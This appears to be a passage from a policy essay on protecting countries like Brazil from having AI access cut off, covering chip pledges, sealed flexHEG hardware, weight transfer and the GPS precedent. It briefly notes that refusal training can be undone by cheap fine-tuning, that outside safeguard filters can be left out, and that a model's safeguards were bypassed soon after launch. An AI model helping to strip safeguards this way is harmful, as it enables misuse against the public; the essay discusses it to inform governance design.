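Another problem with using chips as hostages is that almost every government would like to own more of them, so a host might declare a breach over a minor interruption and keep the chips. If the agreement allowed the host only to switch them off, it would have less reason to cheat, but Brazil would receive no compensation for a real breach.

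An automatic rule could leave less of the decision to the host. Patell and Guest point to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which any participant could report a serious breach to the UN Security Council. Sanctions then returned unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A similar rule for AI would stop a host from backing down when faced with a powerful supplier, but it would also make mistakes more damaging. Under such a rule, the United States might have lost its chips in June 2026 over a shutdown that lasted 19 days.

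Companies own most AI chips, so the US government would bear the loss itself only if it first bought some of them or promised to compensate the owners. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such an arrangement today, and say it is far from obvious that it should.

### Comparing a supplier's gain and loss

Suppose Washington threatens to cut Brazil off unless it drops a tax on American companies, and Brazil refuses. Washington expects to gain $3 billion by carrying out the threat, mainly because other governments would then give in to similar demands. It will hold back only if

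s × p × H > $3 billion,

where H is the value of what the American side could lose, s is the share of that loss that the government treats as its own, and p is the chance that the loss actually happens. All the figures below are invented.

| Device | H | s | p | Expected loss to the government | When it comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company promises to sue | $0.1 billion | 25% | 100% | $0.025 billion | Over months |
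| Treaty requires compensation | $4 billion | 100% | 25% | $1 billion | After years |
| Brazil cuts power to American data centres | $10 billion | 25% | 50% | $1.25 billion | The same day |
| Brazil withholds a mineral that chipmakers need | $16 billion | 50% | 50% | $4 billion | Over months |
| Host seizes chips the US government owns | $5 billion | 100% | 80% | $4 billion | The same day |

Only the last two would stop Washington on their own. The data centres are worth twice as much as the seized chips but deter much less, because they belong to companies and Brazil might not dare to turn them off. The lawsuit is worth more than the table shows, because a court might block the order.

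Withdrawing access would cost Washington about $2.3 billion under the first three devices together, which is not quite enough to deter it. If Brazil moved its own services out of the American data centres, the chance that it would really cut off the centres' power might rise from 50% to 90%. The total would then be about $3.3 billion, and Washington would do better to leave Brazil's access alone. Brazil could therefore get useful protection from several modest devices without persuading the United States to send chips abroad.

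The chips would need topping up as they lost value. If they depreciated evenly over five years, the original $5 billion of chips would be worth $2 billion after three, and the expected loss would be only $1.6 billion. The required pledge could also grow. If Brazil came to rely on American AI so heavily that Washington expected to gain $30 billion from a cut-off, the pledge would have to be worth at least $37.5 billion.

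### States with nothing to pledge, and rivals

A supplier will hand over a hostage, meaning something it would lose by withdrawing access, only to a country that has something it wants. The Stanford memo gives India's data and Brazil's energy as examples, and says it is unclear what leverage states without such assets would have. Malawi, where most homes have no electricity, cannot offer to power a large data centre. It also has no important chip supplier, and its market is so small that losing it would matter little to an American company.

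Such states might do better as a group. Several African governments could negotiate one contract under which a supplier that cut off any member would lose its business with all of them. But if the supplier cut off Malawi, Kenya would have to give up its own access to punish it, and the supplier could offer Kenya a good reason not to. The memo leaves open whether countries can pool their leverage regionally. A poor state may instead have to rely on a third-party reserve, or on access that the supplier has no way to withdraw.

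China is a rival with plenty of leverage through its supply of rare earths, but it can use that leverage without any access guarantee, and the United States is working to reduce its dependence on Chinese rare earths. American companies are unlikely to put their best chips in Chinese data centres, and Washington would probably not allow it. Chips on Chinese soil would also be a very poor hostage, because China is short of advanced chips and would become stronger by seizing them.

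The United States also has more at stake with some countries than with others. A trade dispute with Brazil might be worth a few billion dollars to Washington, and a pledge of similar size could outweigh that. If China feared that the United States would use AI to dominate it, no pledge that Congress would approve could come close to matching what the United States stood to gain. Allies and friendly states need a smaller pledge and have more American investment on their territory that could serve as one, but they would find it hard to enforce the pledge against a country that, in many cases, also protects them.

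## Access that cannot be taken back, and the security case against it

A pledge gives the United States a reason not to cut Brazil off, but the United States could still do it. Brazil would be safer if nobody could switch its models off. But the switch Washington could use to demand a tax concession is also the one it would use to stop a gang from attacking hospitals with an American model.

### The supplier's case for keeping the switch

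When developers release a model, they do not know everything it can do. Amazon's researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards within two days of its launch. Because Anthropic controlled the service, it could take the model offline that week and bring it back in July with a stronger filter for every user. If 20 governments had held their own copies, Anthropic would have had to persuade each of them to install the filter, and attackers could have used any copy without it. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) warn that permanently approving a model is risky because its full potential for misuse may emerge only long after release.

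Every extra copy is also another target for thieves, and a developer that discovers a theft cannot get the weights back. Suppose thieves have a 1% chance each year of stealing any given copy. If the risks are independent, the chance that they steal at least one of 20 copies within three years is 1 − 0.99^60, or about 45%.

A supplier that hosts the model can also watch for distillation (training a rival model on the model's answers), because it sees how many requests each customer sends and what they ask. It can close the account of a customer who sends millions of suspiciously systematic questions. The supplier can't see these requests if the customer runs the model privately.

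Recipient governments change, as Iran's did after it received an American research reactor. A Brazilian ministry that Washington trusts in 2027 could answer to a very different president in 2031. Misuse might also harm people in a country outside the agreement, so Brazil and the United States could not resolve the risk between themselves. A supplier that could not revoke access might reasonably decide not to share its model at all.

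These are good reasons to let a supplier quickly stop a dangerous model or an abusive customer, but much weaker reasons to let it single out a country. The United States could promise to switch a model off in Brazil only when it also switched it off at home. It could still respond to a dangerous flaw, but it would have to hurt its own companies to put pressure on Brazil. This promise would work badly if the Brazilian government were misusing the model, because the United States could stop it only by cutting off Americans as well.

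### Handing over the weights

If Brazil had its own copy of a model's weights, it could keep its requests private and train the model further on Brazilian law or medical records. The US Commerce Department could not end that access with a letter. Brazil would still need chips to run and train the model, and it would not have the next model when that came out.

The developer would lose control of both main kinds of safeguard. One kind consists of separate programs that check requests and answers, which whoever runs the model can leave out. The other comes from training the model to refuse dangerous requests. That training changes the weights, so anyone who holds them can retrain the model. A modest number of examples and far less computing power than the original training needed can be enough to undo the refusals.

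A licensed company could hold the weights under guard, as Belfield suggests for his allied project. That would make theft harder, but the Brazilian government could still order the company to hand over the weights. Transferring weights is more like selling an enrichment plant than selling reactor fuel, because it ends both the recipient's dependence on the supplier and the supplier's control.

### Sealed chips that run a shared model

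Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, would share models between states on AI chips fitted with security devices called *flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, or flexHEGs. For Brazil, they would work roughly like this:

1. A manufacturer seals each AI chip and its memory inside a tamper-resistant enclosure, along with a small *guarantee processor* that controls all data going in and out.
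2. Each device holds its own secret key. Brazil's devices use their keys to prove to the developer that they are genuine and which rules they enforce.
3. The developer encrypts the weights so that only those devices can decrypt them, and sends them to Brazil.
4. Brazilian officials send requests to the devices in their own data centre. The model runs inside the enclosures with its safeguards on, and only the answers come out. The developer sees neither the requests nor the answers, and Brazil never sees the weights.
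5. If someone tries to open an enclosure, sensors make the device erase its keys. It could also burn out tiny fuses that permanently disable the chip.

Petrie and colleagues call the result "irrevocable private black box access", but the hardware alone does not make access irrevocable. In their design, each guarantee processor might need new firmware every three months, to fix security flaws and update the rules, and would block its chip from operating if the firmware did not arrive. They explain that an expiring licence is the only reliable way to switch off a chip remotely, because the chip's owner could block an incoming order to stop. Whoever can withhold the renewal can therefore cut off Brazil's access.

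Suppose five governments, including Brazil and the United States, can sign renewals:

| Signatures needed to keep the chips running | Refusals needed to stop them | Who could cut Brazil off |
|---|---|---|
| The American one | 1 | The United States |
| All five | 1 | Any of the other four |
| Any three | 3 | Three of the other four, acting together |
| Any one | 5 | Nobody, as long as Brazil signs |

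Aarne and Petrie would require every approving government to sign a change to the rules, but would let a smaller number extend the current rules. If one signature were enough for an extension, Brazil alone could keep its chips running. It could also keep using firmware with a known flaw after everyone, including Brazil, had agreed to replace it.

Another option is a *baseline ruleset*, a list of uses that the device always allows even after its other permissions expire. The list could include running a named model with named safeguards. Brazil could keep running that model for as long as its chips lasted, but nobody could reliably correct a mistake in the baseline later.

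### What each side would have to trust

A thief might need to break only one enclosure to get the weights, so the developer would have to trust them all. Brazil would have to trust the guarantee processors, because a hidden flaw in one could act as an off-switch.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that two states that distrust each other could each supply a processor for the device, which could lock itself if the two outputs differed. This would make it harder for either processor to leak secrets. But it would work badly for Brazil, because the United States could lock the device by making its processor produce a wrong output. An open design that both sides had examined in detail would be safer for Brazil, though Brazil would still need to know that the factory had followed the design.

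One proposal for checking the factories is to thoroughly test a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000. If an attacker slipped in 1,000 compromised devices, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one. That is useful against a state that needs thousands of chips to train a forbidden model in secret. But the chance falls to 0.1% for a thief who needs only one compromised device to steal the weights. Other precautions would have to provide most of the protection against theft, such as allocating devices to customers at random so that a thief could not choose where the compromised one went.

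### How mature the hardware is in 2026

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 ways of governing AI through hardware. It rates flexHEGs and hardware off-switches as technically plausible, though they lack working prototypes. Requiring several governments to approve a training run is further off, and the paper calls it speculative.

Some of the parts already exist. Nvidia's H100 chips can protect a computation from the machine's owner and prove which firmware they are running. But Ansari reports that this protection did not yet cover work spread over several chips, and a model as large as Kimi K3 needs at least 15. Nvidia has said it plans to add multi-chip protection in a later generation.

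Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the full technology, which would then take another four years to spread widely. If they started in January 2027, it would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Brazil could probably start sooner, because one country's access needs far fewer chips than a global treaty. Petrie and colleagues expect early versions to rely heavily on locks, seals and cameras.

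Ansari argues that because no hardware can resist every attack, governments should aim for hardware that reveals tampering, as IAEA inspections are meant to reveal diversion of nuclear material. That standard is sensible for a treaty, since other states can respond once they detect cheating, but it is not good enough for protecting model weights. A developer that found a broken seal would know that someone might have copied its model, but it could do nothing about the copy.

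Most current proposals are also about making AI easier to stop. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposed international agreements and finds kill switches in four. Seven rely on inspectors at the site, which suggests that few of their designers would trust sealed chips alone. The agreements are meant to prevent catastrophic risks, so unsurprisingly none of the comparison's categories concerns protecting a user from an unjustified shutdown. Engineers would have to design that protection almost from scratch.

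### Fixed rules and discretionary shut-off

A supplier could instead keep the switch and agree to use it only for stated breaches. Under a fixed rule, every device would stop in the same circumstances, such as when someone tried to run the model without its safeguards. If shut-off were discretionary, an official could refuse to renew a particular device's licence for reasons the chip could not check.

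Fixed rules would protect Brazil better, but states could still write a rule that targets Brazil without naming it. Aarne and Petrie point out that a group of states could vote to slow down a type of chip used mainly by one country. Brazil would therefore want a veto over changes to the rules.

Location checks work partly by fixed rule and partly at the discretion of whoever owns the servers. A device can prove roughly where it is by how quickly it exchanges messages with a trusted server nearby, and it can lock itself if it gets no reply. If the messages are anonymous, the server's owner cannot single out one ministry's devices. The owner could still cut off the whole country by shutting down every server near it, unless the devices also accepted replies from servers run by other states.

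Misuse is the hardest breach to define in a rule, because it often depends on what people do with an answer. Petrie and colleagues point out that a chip running a search for software flaws cannot detect whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them, so a rule against such searches would also stop defenders. A daily limit on answers would slow copying of the model through its outputs, but it might also delay work at a busy hospital.

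Chips could enforce rules about where the weights go and which safeguards are on, but people would have to judge accusations of misuse. Belfield proposes an international agency to check countries' safeguards. He thinks it could grow out of the existing network of government AI safety institutes, starting with joint tests of models and later trying out inspections of data centres.

That agency would be well placed to judge whether Brazil's laws met a standard. It would find it much harder to decide within hours whether Brazilian intelligence officers had used a model to break into a neighbouring country's network, especially if the evidence came from American spies who would not share it.

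One solution would be to treat emergencies and accusations differently. In an emergency, the supplier could immediately suspend a model for everyone, but the suspension would lapse after 14 days unless an independent panel renewed it. To cut off a single country or only foreigners, the supplier would need the panel's agreement first. Neither the supplier nor the accused country would have a vote on the panel.

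The June 2026 order covered only foreigners, so it would have needed the panel's agreement. If Washington had suspended the models for everyone instead, the suspension would have lapsed on 26 June, five days before Fable 5 returned. The drawback of the first rule is that a supplier with good evidence against one government would have to wait for the panel or cut off access for everyone.

### The test of satellite navigation

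The United States has already given up one way of interfering with a service used worldwide. Selective Availability made the civilian GPS signal less accurate. Clinton (2000), in *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, announced that it would end at midnight on 1 May and that civilian users would get positions up to ten times more accurate. He had committed in 1996 to ending it by 2006.

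He also said that the United States had shown it could deny GPS signals in a particular region when its security was threatened. An official repeated this in a briefing that the White House (2000) published. The US government's page *Selective Availability* explains that the old feature worked only worldwide, so using it also made GPS less accurate for American civilians. In March 2003, just after the invasion of Iraq began, the government said it could prevent hostile use of GPS in a war zone without disrupting civilian use elsewhere.

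In September 2007 President Bush accepted the Pentagon's recommendation to stop buying GPS satellites that could degrade the civilian signal worldwide, according to the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2007). This made the 2000 decision to stop degrading the signal very hard to reverse. But the United States still operated the satellites and could still block the signal in a chosen region, so it had given up only the tool that also hurt its own citizens. A country worried about coercion over AI would want it to give up the targeted tool instead.

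Neither concession stopped other countries from building their own systems. China had started work on BeiDou in 1994, according to the State Council Information Office's *China's BeiDou Navigation Satellite System in the New Era* (2022), and the system began offering worldwide service in 2020. The European Commission recommended building Galileo in February 1999, more than a year before the United States stopped degrading the GPS signal.

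The European Commission's *Galileo* (1999) objected to relying on safety-critical systems outside European control. The Commission also worried that the United States might change GPS or start charging for it, and it wanted European companies to share in a market it expected to reach €40 billion by 2005. It thought that developing a system with other countries would probably be cheapest, and it asked for firm guarantees against disruption and a full role in controlling the system. The United States refused to share control of GPS, mainly for military reasons, and the Commission recommended an independent system costing €2.2 billion to €2.9 billion.

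Americans found the security argument for Galileo hard to believe. According to the Washington think tank CSIS, they saw no chance that the United States would shut off GPS for Europe, and many suspected that Europe really wanted a commercial advantage. But a European Commission document quoted in Times Higher Education's *Commission warning 'rings alarm bell' for consequences of Galileo failure* warned that civilian users might lose GPS in a crisis and complained of "a total absence of guarantee and responsibility". The European Space Agency's *Why Europe needs Galileo* gives independence as the main reason for the project.

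Besides worrying about a cut-off, Europe had commercial reasons to build Galileo and wanted a say in running the system, so Woodward and Rogoyski oversimplify when they claim that the possibility of a cut-off was enough. China's motives were broader still. Its government describes BeiDou as part of its national security and development strategy and emphasises self-reliance, so an American guarantee would probably not have stopped China from building it.

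There is some evidence that removing the ability to degrade a service reassures people more than promising not to use it. The United States said in 2000 that it had no intention of ever degrading the GPS signal again. Seven years later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, an American advisory board still thought that including the unused feature in satellites was causing international mistrust. For AI, this suggests that a supplier should give up the power to restrict access before its customers start building alternatives, and that even then the states with the most money and ambition may build them.

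States without their own satellites gained from this competition. The Commission had argued that two compatible systems could back each other up. A receiver that uses GPS, Galileo and BeiDou depends less on any one government. The Belfer Center's *China's BeiDou* warns that relying on BeiDou may make other states more vulnerable to Beijing, but that danger is greatest for a state that uses only BeiDou.

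### Which risks rise and which fall

| Arrangement | What the supplier can still withhold | Can the recipient remove the safeguards? | Who can fix a flaw after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access, supplier decides | Everything, at once | No | The supplier, for everyone |
| Hosted access, panel decides | Everything, if the panel agrees | No | The supplier, for everyone |
| Sealed chips that need no American renewal | New models and new chips | Only by defeating the security | The recipient, by installing an update |
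| Weights in the recipient's hands | New models and new chips | Yes | The recipient, by installing an update |

With sealed chips or its own copy of the weights, Brazil would have much less to fear from American pressure. It would also be better protected against the developer going bankrupt, reading its requests or secretly replacing the model with a cheaper one. But thieves would have more places to attack, and the developer would have fewer ways to detect misuse or copying. A flaw that the developer could previously have fixed overnight might remain for years.

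As a compromise, the supplier could keep the power to cut off access to its newest models and give it up for older ones. The security case against irrevocable access is strongest in the first months after release, when nobody fully understands what a model can do. After a year, developers know much more about its weaknesses. By then, attackers can also download open-weight models that are about as good on most measures, so an irrevocable copy in Brazil would add little danger.

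For the same reason, it would add little to what Brazil could download for itself. The main benefit would be a fallback that Brazilian offices already knew how to use and that did not come from China. If frontier access is again worth 100 a year to Brazil and a ready open-weight fallback is worth 70, then with a familiar year-old model worth 85, Brazil would lose 15 a year in a cut-off instead of 30. The threat of a cut-off would then be worth half as much to Washington.

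Hacking ability may justify a longer wait before release, because on some tests open-weight models are further behind in hacking than in other skills. A year-old version of Mythos could still be more dangerous than any model attackers could download. The supplier could keep such a model hosted for longer, or eventually release it only on sealed chips.

Access to narrower models could become irrevocable sooner. An attacker who removed the safeguards from a small model trained to read medical scans would gain very little, because the model would have few dangerous abilities. Its developer could give Brazil the weights on the day of release. This would not work for a model that finds software flaws, however narrow, because that ability is itself dangerous.

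The agreement could set a date for each general model, such as 12 months after release, when Brazil would receive a copy that nobody could take back. The panel could delay the transfer if testers found a specific dangerous capability that attackers could not already get from open-weight models. Without the comparison with open-weight models, a supplier could cite some danger in almost any model and never hand one over.
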